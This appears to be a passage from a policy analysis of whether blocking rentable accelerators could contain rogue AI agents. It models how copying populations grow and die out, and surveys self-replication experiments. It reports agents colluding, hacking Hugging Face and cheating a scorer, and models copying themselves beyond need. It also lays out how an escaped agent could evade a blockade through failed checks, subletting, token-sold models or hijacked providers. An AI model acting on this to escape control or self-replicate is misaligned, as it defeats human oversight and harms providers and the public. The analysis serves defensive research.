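imec's test also shows how much ability an agent would lose on a smaller machine. The researchers took 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of fairly long software-engineering problems, and gave them to a suitable open-weight model on each type of hardware. Every model worked through Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, over the internet.

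| Model and hardware | Tasks solved | Sessions before it felt slow | Cost of running all 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, one H200 | 37.1% | 32 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four H200s | 41.9% | 32 | $7.19 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | 63.3% | Fewer than 8 | $71.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's service | 62.5% | Not applicable | $98 |

The costs are for rented hardware, except for Opus, where the figure is what Anthropic charges. The model on a single accelerator solved about 24 of the 64 tasks. The model on four accelerators solved only about three more, a difference too small to mean much in a set of this size. The model on a full server solved about 40, as many as Opus, but renting the server for the job cost 44 times as much as renting the single accelerator. Per solved task, the small model cost about 7 cents and the large one $1.76. An agent that supports itself with easy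 work might therefore do better running many copies of a small model than a few copies of a more capable one.

The smallest model needed no data-centre chip, and imec ran it on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. With one session running, tasks took almost three times as long as with Claude Code, and the machine could not handle more than one or two sessions at once. People buy these machines, so a refusal to rent out computing power would not affect them.

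SWE-Bench Pro probably understates the advantage of larger models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were level in imec's test, which used shorter tasks. But in the comparison that Moonshot published with K3, GLM-5.2 scored 13% on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of much longer coding tasks, while Opus 4.8 scored 40% and K3 scored 42%. A rogue agent has to manage its own work for weeks without help, which is closer to the long tasks. By that standard, a model like K3 would suit an agent built on open weights better than GLM-5.2. K3 needs one B300 server or four H100 servers, whereas eight B200s were enough for GLM-5.2.

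An agent that runs on open weights can make this trade by moving to a smaller model when hardware is short. A closed model that has escaped with its own weights can round them more coarsely, but it still won't fit on a single accelerator. It could install a small open-weight model there and give it instructions, but that model would be a different, weaker system and might not follow them. If a blockade left the escaped model with only scattered single accelerators, it could run models that fail most of imec's tasks, but it couldn't run itself.

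## How much of the remaining capacity an agent could obtain

In the standard case, 99% coverage leaves 10,000 accelerators, or 1,250 servers, and an agent running Kimi K3 needs one to four servers. But the 10,000 figure assumes that participating providers always recognise the agent, so it is too low. It also counts machines that other customers are already using, so it is much too high as a measure of what the agent could rent.

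### Failed checks

The miss rate, *m*, is the share of a participating provider's capacity that the agent could still rent because checks fail. Adding it to the formula gives

*R* = *N*[(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*]

The first term in the brackets covers the providers outside the blockade, and the second covers the failures of those inside it. With 99% coverage and an assumed miss rate of 1%, the failures add 9,900 accelerators to the original 10,000, so the residual nearly doubles to 19,900.

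Even full coverage would not bring the residual below *N* × *m*. If every provider in the world joined, a 1% miss rate would still leave 10,000 accelerators, as many as 99% coverage with perfect checks. At that miss rate, signing up enough small providers to raise coverage from 99% to 99.9% would cut the residual by only 45%, from 19,900 to 10,990, compared with 90% if checks were perfect. Organisers could reach the same 10,990 by leaving coverage at 99% and reducing the miss rate to 0.1%, which might be easier than recruiting a hundred more companies.

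Nobody has measured the miss rate, and it probably depends on the size of the order. A provider has much more reason to look closely at a stranger who wants a thousand servers than at one who wants a single server for a month. A miss rate of 1% might be about right for the large order but far too low for the small one.

A small buyer also needs only one provider to accept it by mistake. Suppose each of the 84 providers that make up 95% of the market had an independent 1% chance of accepting the agent. The chance that at least one would accept it is 57%. Providers could reduce this chance by telling each other whom they had refused, which would make their decisions no longer independent. A population of agents that needs thousands of servers depends less on whether any one provider makes a mistake than on the total capacity of all the providers that do.

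### Capacity that other customers hold

Most of the 19,900 accelerators already have tenants. Assuming 5% are vacant, the agent can choose from about 995 accelerators, or 124 servers. The table shows how the number of vacant servers changes with both assumptions, for a million accelerators and 99% coverage.

| Miss rate | 1% vacant | 5% vacant | 20% vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 servers | 62 servers | 250 servers |
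| 1% | 24 servers | 124 servers | 497 servers |
| 5% | 74 servers | 371 servers | 1,487 servers |

There is no published occupancy rate for the whole market, and reports from the autumn of 2026 differ on how much capacity was available. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero." By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. If both accounts are right, vacancy can change a lot within ten weeks, and an agent that found nothing in September might have found several machines to choose from by December.

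Marketplaces that rent out single cards show some of what a newcomer can get without a contract. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects listings from two of them, RunPod and Vast.ai. In mid-November it listed 5 offers for an Nvidia chip with 119 gigabytes of memory, and 14 and 15 for two versions of a 96-gigabyte workstation card. These figures don't suggest a large stock, though an offer may cover more than one machine.

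An agent that can wait will have more accelerators available to it, because existing contracts expire. Assuming the contracts on the 19,900 accelerators last a year on average, about 1,660 come up for renewal each month. Many existing tenants will renew, and the agent would have to outbid other customers for the rest.

Some tenants also sublet. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers say some AI start-ups have been quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. Latent Space described the same practice in 2024, when start-ups with multi-year contracts no longer needed the machines and resold the time to recover some of the money.

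Subletting matters to a blockade because the tenant may never have agreed to take part. Suppose tenants sublet 1% of the participating providers' 990,000 accelerators, and the tenants subletting a tenth of that capacity don't check their customers. That would put another 990 accelerators within the agent's reach, nearly doubling the estimate of 995. All of them would be vacant, since the tenants are looking for someone to use them. Either the blockade would have to bind tenants as well as providers, or the miss rate would have to include what tenants let through.

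### Accelerators in the wrong places

The 995 vacant accelerators can run a large model only if enough of them are in the same place. The 10,000 accelerators outside the blockade belong to small companies, which have about 400 each if they resemble the average of the 125 smallest providers. At 5% vacancy, each company has 20 free accelerators, which make up two complete servers with four accelerators left over. Two servers are enough to run Kimi K3 if they hold H200s, but not if they hold H100s. None of these companies would have enough free servers for the twenty-server model in Wijk's calculation.

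Real vacancies are less evenly spread than this. A small provider that loses its main tenant may have half its machines free while its competitors have none. This helps an agent with a large model, because twenty empty servers in one building are more useful to it than two in each of ten buildings.

The capacity behind failed checks could be just as scattered. If every participant's checks missed 1% of its capacity and 5% of that was vacant, the agent could obtain 260 GPUs from a provider with CoreWeave's 520,000. It could obtain 12 from Voltage Park's cluster of 24,000, and less than a full eight-GPU server from a provider with fewer than 16,000. But the average miss rate would also be 1% if checks failed completely at one provider in a hundred and worked perfectly at the rest, and the agent could then obtain every vacant machine at the provider that failed.

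With ideal grouping, the 995 accelerators could run 31 installations of K3 if they were all H100s, or 62 if they were all H200s. If the 995 are counted as H100-equivalents, they would amount to about 55 B300 servers, each running its own installation. They could run six copies of Wijk's ten-terabyte model. Poor grouping would lower all these numbers, and in the worst case the agent would have only single accelerators, which can run only small models.

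### What a server would cost

A blockade would also raise prices at the providers it doesn't cover. Participating providers would turn away some honest customers along with the agent, such as people who can't or won't prove who they are, and these customers would look for machines elsewhere. Assuming they accounted for 1% of the participants' business, they would want 9,900 accelerators, but the uncovered providers have only 10,000 in total, with about 500 vacant. Prices there would rise until most of these customers gave up.

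Meanwhile, customers of uncovered providers who could pass the checks would move to participating providers, where the refused customers had left machines free and prices were lower. The total number of accelerators would not have changed, so the overall shortage need not get worse. But the agent would be competing for the uncovered machines with people who could not rent elsewhere.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two hourly prices for mid-October. An index of actual neocloud transactions gave $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53. The advertised figure is perhaps closer to what an unknown customer would pay. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave late November prices for newer chips. The table converts all of these prices into the rent for a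 year of continuous use.

| Accelerator and hourly price | One server for a year | One server at ten times the price | Enough servers for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.74 (transactions) | $192,000 | $1.92 million | $768,000 (four servers) |
| H100, $3.53 (advertised) | $247,000 | $2.47 million | $990,000 (four servers) |
| B200, $9.52 | $667,000 | $6.67 million | $1.33 million (two servers) |
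| B300, $10.85 | $760,000 | $7.60 million | $760,000 (one server) |

At current prices, K3 costs about the same to run on one new server as on four old ones. The new server, a B300, rents for $87 an hour. If 12 copies shared it, each running at 50 tokens a second, each would have to earn about $7 an hour to cover the rent. An agent that can program competently could probably earn that. At ten times the price, each copy would have to earn $72 an hour around the clock, which would be much harder.

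High prices limit a population of agents more than a single agent. Renting all 124 vacant servers would cost about $24 million a year at the H100 transaction price and $238 million at ten times that price. An agent trying only to survive could rent just one server.

A tenfold rise is an extreme case. H100 rents less than doubled during the rush of 2023, from about $4.70 an hour to over $8, according to Latent Space. At $27.40 an hour, an owner who kept an H100 rented out would recover $50,000 in eleven weeks. Latent Space put the cost of installing one in a data centre in 2024 at that much or more, excluding electricity and cooling. Returns like that would tempt people to buy accelerators and rent them to anyone, and tempt participants to leave the blockade. Prices could probably stay that high only if governments also restricted who could buy the chips.

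### The developer's own machines

An agent can also get compute that isn't for rent. In the best-documented incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and did not need to rent accelerators.

On 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). Cotra was one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack that followed. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of those worked together on the attack. Most of the 700 were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

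OpenAI's technical report shows that the agents ran in the company's own research environment and that the main model was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release. The models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute," OpenAI wrote in a statement covered by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was supplying that compute for the test.

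The agents did use other people's machines, but for different purposes. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and stored files in an account on another company's platform. They also relayed traffic through a customer's machine at Modal, a cloud company. Quartz (2026) reports that they gained access to four accounts on four outside services. Relaying traffic and storing files take very little computing power, and an ordinary processor can do both.

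A rental blockade would not have stopped any of this. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, so the accelerators may well have belonged to a cloud provider, but the provider's customer was OpenAI, and it could not have refused to serve the agents without refusing the company. The Modal account also belonged to a genuine customer. A blockade would have mattered only if the agents had copied a model's weights out of OpenAI and needed somewhere else to run them.

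OpenAI ended the main model's activity on 25 July by stopping all training and inference with it, 17 days after agents in the test first reached the internet. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found after the others. A developer can do this without anyone else's agreement, which is a great advantage over a blockade, but it has to notice the problem first. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the shutdown, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

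Cotra expects the next such agents to be harder to notice. In late August, she wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. The July agents tried to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden. Assuming a hidden operation took a thousandth of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, it would have 1,740 of them and pay no rent. That is more than the 995 that a rogue agent could find vacant on the rental market in the standard case.

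### Hijacked providers

An agent that has left its developer's machines could break into a provider instead of renting from one. In a 1 September post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue will "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies." He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences greatly, and companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

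The quantities support the concern. A hijacker can take machines that other customers are using, so vacancy and price don't limit how many it can get the way they limit a renter. The 995 accelerators in the standard case are only 0.2% of CoreWeave's GPUs, or about 4% of Voltage Park's cluster. An agent that took over an average small provider would have 400 accelerators in one place, which is enough for Wijk's ten-terabyte model. But customers would soon complain if their machines stopped working, so an agent that took a few idle servers might keep them longer than one that took everything.

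*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) describes neoclouds and companies that sell inference as targets for attackers, and lists recent breaches at two of them, Lightning AI and Fireworks. Neither breach is known to have involved a rogue agent running copies of itself. Jack Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI* that researchers have built prototype malware that can run its own AI model on the graphics chips of machines it has infected.

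Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that a more capable version of OpenAI's swarm could take over computers across the whole internet (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). The headline gives a timeframe of 6 to 12 months. The security experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security measures can largely control the risk. Even if Amodei is right, the number of computers an agent controls is a poor guide to how large a model it can run. Most computers have no accelerator with enough memory for a strong model, and a million laptops in different homes can't replace a server whose chips exchange data at very high speed.

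### Consumer graphics cards

Epoch AI's estimates of the world's AI compute leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers. Many people own these cards, and anyone can buy one in a shop. Some are also for rent. Latent Space reported in 2024 that former cryptocurrency-mining cards were flooding the cloud market, where they could run models of up to about 10 billion parameters quite well.

Memory limits what an agent could do with gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the largest, has 32 gigabytes. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on one card if it is rounded to 4 bits. Kimi K3's files would fill 55 cards, again assuming 90% of the memory is usable. The cards also lack a server's fast links. Still, Latent Space reported that skilled users could run a model with 405 billion parameters on a small cluster of old mining cards, so larger models are not completely out of reach.

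An agent could afford many small machines. The DGX Spark, the desktop machine on which imec ran its smallest model, uses the 119-gigabyte chip in overfeed.news' list. The chip typically rented for 37 cents an hour, or about $3,300 a year, which is less than half a percent of the rent for a B300 server.

### Models rented by the token

An agent built on an open-weight model may not need an accelerator of its own. Many companies run such models on their machines and charge customers for input and output tokens. The agent's program, files and instructions can sit on an ordinary rented computer, which sends each request to one of these companies and receives the model's answer. One of them, Featherless.AI, whose founder wrote Latent Space's article, offered about 2,000 open models at a flat rate starting at $10 a month when the article was published.

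A shortage of vacant servers hardly limits this kind of access, because a server that already handles dozens of sessions can usually take one more. The agent's share of a large provider's traffic would also be too small to stand out. Selling tokens is a different business from renting out accelerators, so a blockade could cover 99% of rentable chips without including any company that sells tokens. If it did include these companies, they would have to check customers who spend $10, whereas a server rental is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

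At least one model has already switched suppliers on its own. Robert Wiblin describes a case from METR's 2026 research in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model through an account that had no credit left. Claude searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead. Claude was trying to finish a task and was itself still running on its developer's service, but a rogue agent short of compute could do the same.

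Buying access by the token does not help a closed model that has escaped with its own weights, because no company outside its developer's control offers that model. It could upload its weights to a rented machine, but it would then need the same servers as before. A blockade of accelerators therefore restricts an escaped closed model much more than an agent that can run on any open model sold by the token.

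## When a copying population grows, levels off or dies out

The number of vacant servers limits how many a population of copies can hold at once. Whether the population reaches that limit depends on how fast its copies gain servers and how fast they lose them to providers, police or unpaid bills. If they lose servers faster than they gain them, the population dies out, even if thousands of accelerators remain outside the blockade.

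### A model borrowed from ecology

Ecologists have a simple model of this situation. In 1969 Richard Levins described a species that lives in many separate patches of habitat. It dies out in a patch now and then, and migrants from occupied patches settle in empty ones. The model tracks only the share of patches that are occupied, not how many animals live in each. In 1987 Russell Lande added habitat loss and applied the model to the northern spotted owl. In his version, migrants keep arriving at ruined patches, where they can't settle.

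*Extinction threshold in metapopulation models* (Ovaskainen and Hanski, 2003) gives the main lesson from this work, which is that a species goes extinct once its habitat falls below a critical share, even though some suitable habitat remains. It also cites field evidence from the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly that lives in dry meadows in south-west Finland. The butterfly occurs in well-connected groups of meadows and is missing from many groups below the predicted threshold.

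For rogue agents, each server is a patch and a blockade is habitat loss. The model needs four quantities:

- *h* = 1 − *c* is the open share of rentable servers.
- *p* is the share of rentable servers that the population holds.
- *b* is the rate at which each occupied server gains another when all servers are open.
- *d* is the rate at which the population loses each server.

In the examples below, *b* is 0.5 a day and *d* is 0.02 a day. Each server then adds another every two days if all providers are open, and it lasts 50 days on average. The standard case of a million accelerators has 125,000 servers.

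### An agent that searches at random

Suppose the agent's copies try providers at random, like migrating butterflies. The population then changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *b* *p* (*h* − *p*) − *d* *p*

The first term is the gains, and the second is the losses. An attempt succeeds only if it lands on an open server that the population doesn't already hold, and the share of such servers is *h* − *p*. Gains and losses balance at *p* = *h* − *d*/*b*, where the population levels off. If *h* is below *d*/*b*, losses always exceed gains and the population dies out. With the assumed rates, *d*/*b* is 0.04, so coverage above 96% ends the population.

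At 99% coverage, the population shrinks because a server does not, on average, replace itself. If every provider were open, a server would add 25 others during its 50 days. When only one attempt in a hundred reaches an open provider, it adds an average of a quarter of a server. Bascompte (2003), in *Extinction thresholds*, points out that the same equation describes an infectious disease, with vaccinated people in place of ruined habitat. Vaccination can eliminate a disease without reaching everyone, and for the same reason a blockade could eliminate this population without reaching every provider.

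Even a shrinking population would take a long time to die out. At 99% coverage it shrinks by 1.5% a day, so it halves every 46 days, and 100 servers take about ten months to fall to one. At 97% coverage, halving takes 139 days. Ovaskainen and Hanski find the same pattern in ecology, where species just below the survival threshold decline most slowly. Ecologists call the species that are doomed but still present an extinction debt. Organisers of a blockade might still see hundreds of active servers months after reaching enough coverage to make the population die out, and conclude that the blockade wasn't working.

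Failed checks raise the share of servers left open. With a 1% miss rate, 99% coverage leaves 1.99% of servers open, which is still below the 4% threshold. But with a 5% miss rate, 5% of servers would stay open even if every provider joined, so the population would survive.

### An agent that knows which providers are open

A butterfly can't find out in advance which meadows are gone. An agent can keep a list of the providers that refused it and share the list with its copies. If no attempt is wasted on a closed provider, the equation becomes

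d*p*/d*t* = *b* *p* (1 − *p*/*h*) − *d* *p*

and the population levels off at *p* = *h*(1 − *d*/*b*). With the assumed rates, that is 96% of whatever the blockade leaves. At 99% coverage the population fills about 1,200 of the 1,250 remaining servers, and starting from a single server it gets nine tenths of the way there in under three weeks.

| Coverage | Servers left | Held after random search | Held by an agent that knows |
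|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12,500 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| 95% | 6,250 | 1,250 | 6,000 |
| 99% | 1,250 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 125 | 0 | 120 |

In these figures, every open server counts as vacant. If only the 124 vacant servers from the earlier example were available, the informed population would level off at about 119.

Coverage now sets only the ceiling on the population's size. The population survives whenever *b* exceeds *d*, so providers would have to remove servers faster than the copies gain them to end it, which here means in under two days on average. Slower removal still lowers the ceiling. If servers lasted five days, the population would hold 750 of the 1,250 servers.

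Ovaskainen and Hanski compare two very similar models for a species that starts with ten patches. If migrants scatter blindly over a fixed area, the species dies out once six patches are left. If losing patches doesn't make the remaining ones harder to find, it survives until only two are left. They think the first model better describes most animals in shrinking habitat. For an agent, the second model is probably closer, because there are few providers to learn about. Nanos and colleagues counted 209, and a single copy could try them all in 35 hours, assuming ten minutes per enquiry.

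Even an agent that kept no list might do better than the random-search equation suggests. The equation assumes that a refusal takes as long as a success, which is two days. At 99% coverage, the agent meets about 99 refusals for each acceptance. If each new server instead took two days of earning and setup plus ten minutes per refusal, the refusals would add less than 17 hours, and the agent would still gain servers many times faster than it lost them. Each refusal would have to take about 11.6 hours before the population began to shrink. Slow application procedures could therefore strengthen a blockade even if they never identified anyone.

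Both equations also assume that every copy can reach every server equally easily. Bascompte describes networks where this is false. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in 2001 that computer viruses persisted even when many machines had suitable protection. They traced this to a few computers with an enormous number of connections, which keep an infection going even when it spreads slowly and can remove the threshold altogether. But such networks are very sensitive to the loss of their best-connected members. In the rental market, the nearest equivalents are perhaps the marketplaces, each of which connects renters to many small owners. If so, a marketplace would be worth recruiting into the blockade before a provider of the same size.

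### Chance, shared weaknesses and money

A small population can die out by bad luck even when the equations predict growth. If each server adds new ones and is lost independently of the others, and there is plenty of room to grow, a population of *n* servers dies out with probability (*d*/*b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the assumed rates, this probability is 4% for one server and 0.16% for two. If servers lasted only five days, it would be 40% for one server and 1% for five. Chance therefore helps the defenders mostly in the first days, before there are several copies in different places.

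The calculation is too favourable to the agent if its servers tend to fail together. Ovaskainen and Hanski show that correlated patches behave like a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two is *r*, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many patches there are. With a correlation of 0.1 (assumed), 1,200 servers would be about as safe as ten independent ones. Copies of one agent have the same weights, similar habits and perhaps the same sources of income. A provider that works out how to recognise one copy can tell other providers what to look for, which may do more damage than removing the same number of servers one at a time.

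Some species also fail to grow once they become too rare, for example because they can't find mates. Bascompte describes a study of gypsy moths, an invasive pest in North America, which estimated that colonies with fewer than about 107 trapped males died out by themselves. Killing 80% of the moths was usually enough to eradicate a small colony. An agent that fits on one server doesn't have this weakness, because it can start copying itself again from a single surviving server. But Wijk's ten-terabyte model needs twenty H100 servers in one place, so removing one would stop the model until that server was replaced.

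The agent also has to pay for its growth. Suppose a B300 server earns 1.5 times its rent of $87 an hour, and providers ask new customers for a deposit of one month's rent, about $62,500 (both assumptions). Saving the deposit takes 60 days, so each server adds about 0.017 new servers a day. That is less than the assumed loss of 0.02 a day, so the population shrinks even without a blockade. Without deposits, it could grow much faster. But if the rent doubled, each server would earn less than it cost, and the agent would have to give servers up regardless of the providers' checks.

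A larger population also costs more to run. At the H100 transaction price, 1,200 servers cost about $230 million a year. Ngo's argument that heavy spending attracts the police applies fully here, which suggests that *d* would rise as the population grew. The population might then level off well below 1,200.

### The Palisade experiment

The clearest evidence that a model can do the copying itself comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In May 2026, Air and colleagues there reported more than 1,000 runs in which they told a model to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model on it. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

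| Model and hardware | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, two H100s | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, one A100 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, one A100 | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one A100 | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

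The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs of the basic test. Counting those refusals, it made a copy in only 7% of runs.

The last two columns matter more for a blockade than the overall rate, because an agent that rents a server controls it from the start and only needs to install itself. Once in control, Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy 57% of the time and Opus 4.6 83% of the time. All three Claude models broke in almost every time, so the rise in their overall rate from 6% to 81% within a year came from better installation, which an agent also needs on a rented server.

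Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. It installed itself on the second machine, that copy installed itself on the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth, with no human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the second step succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%.

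At that pace a server could make 27 copies a day, more than fifty times the assumed *b* of 0.5, so the copying itself is unlikely to limit growth. Finding the next machine is harder, but the experiment simplified it. The prompt named the target, every target had suitable accelerators, and the researchers had built each one with a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defences. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding real servers that are both vulnerable and well enough equipped. Even with targets this easy, a copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts has to last for more than three attempts on average to replace itself, and one that succeeds in 6% has to last for about 17.

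Several security specialists thought the result less alarming than it sounded. One critic, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the system "a worm with a planner attached." According to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected even moderate monitoring to make the outcome much less frightening. O'Reilly also thought sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would give the intruder away. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins called the experiment a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and thought a model as large as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself. Watkins was more worried about criminals using such agents.

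The paper acknowledges that the targets were weak and that large transfers and unusual accelerator use can be detected, but says the traffic may not stand out because companies working with AI move large models all the time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies took a median of ten days to discover an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, went much further, telling The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because it had no defenders and so couldn't show how quickly people would remove the copies.

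Most of the objections concern hacking and are weaker against an agent that pays for its servers. A cloud provider has no reason to be suspicious when a customer downloads an open-weight model onto a rented server, since many customers rent servers to do this. But Watkins' objection about size also applies to an agent that rents.

### Other replication tests

Earlier tests gave models parts of the task. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new machines and keeping access to those machines. The five models they tested did not pose a credible threat at the time but succeeded at many of the parts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found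 that the best models were consistently good at obtaining compute, including navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI cautions that a model that passed every part might still fail at the whole task. Palisade's later results suggest that installation, at least, has become much easier for models.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring a rate of spread, using a test network of 33 virtual machines. In fifteen runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached up to seven generations, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If growth was steady, each infected machine infected about 0.4 others a day, which is close to the assumed *b*. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the researchers left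 the network deliberately vulnerable and the copies all used one shared pool of accelerators instead of finding their own. When the researchers tested that last step separately, with real accelerators attached, it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic think small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices such as television boxes, with a population that doubles in days. A blockade of accelerators would not affect these devices. In a network of eight simulated devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the devices required no login and that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too large for them. Gregory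 Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified, and their forecast depends on small models improving as fast as they have in the past.

Such a population would also be very slow at anything else. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 real television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the 15 boxes would need a day to write what one copy on a good server, producing 50 tokens a second, could write in eleven minutes. The boxes' output might be enough to survive, but it would leave little for earning money or doing research.

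All these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to copy itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would make copies without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of services that were overloaded or at risk of being shut down, and more than half showed a marked tendency to create more copies than the job required. In one task, Qwen-2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved the same problem every time without making any extra. The models were managing computers they had permission to use, so the result doesn't show that they would spread to new ones, but it does suggest that *b* depends on an agent's inclinations as well as its abilities.

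### Rates that nobody has measured

None of these tests had an agent earn money, rent a server with it and repeat the process, so there is no measured value of *b* for a population that rents. How long a refusal delays an agent is also unknown, and that delay largely determines which of the two equations is more accurate.

The nearest figures for *d* come from other situations. OpenAI took 17 days to stop its agents in July, but they were running on its own machines. Mandiant's median of ten days is for discovering intruders, who are plainly breaking the law. If providers removed half of all rogue customers within ten days, *d* would be about 0.07. With *b* still at 0.5, a population that searched at random would die out if coverage exceeded 86%, while an informed one would still fill 86% of the residual. But a customer who pays on time and harms nobody could last much longer than ten days,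 in which case *d* might be lower than the 0.02 assumed here.

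## How much compute self-improvement takes

Copying an agent adds workers, but each copy is only as capable as the original. To become more capable, an agent has to change its model or the software around it. The compute required ranges from a few thousand dollars' worth of inference to hundreds of thousands of accelerators running all year.

### From better prompts to a new model

The self-improvements that take the least compute leave the agent's weights unchanged. An agent can rewrite its own instructions, build better tools, and test which changes help, using only inference. In imec's test, running 64 coding tasks with GLM-5.2 cost $71, so comparing a hundred versions of a prompt on those tasks would cost about $7,100. The same trial and error can improve training methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve,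 a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithm changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 72 billion parameters on 14.8 billion tokens to make it follow instructions. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 6.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. If each H100 does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about a fifth of its 8-bit peak, a server with eight H100s would need 23 days.

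Memory may be a bigger problem than time. Training requires storing the weights, a correction for each weight and some running averages, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter in total. A model with 72 billion parameters then needs 1.15 terabytes, almost twice what an H100 server has. Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, or about 560 H100s, although 32 are enough to run it. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small add-on need much less memory.

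In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the hardware time, and machines in different places can do it because they can use weights that are a few updates old. Reinforcement learning therefore suits an agent with scattered servers better than other kinds of training do. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet by the end of 2025 was INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. However, Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

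Training a new large model from scratch is a much bigger job, but a small organisation can now do it. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project with ten full-time staff, began training a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Marin plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months, using GPUs at CoreWeave (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). A charitable foundation donated the compute, and the planned end of this stage is 1 December (Open Athena, 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*).

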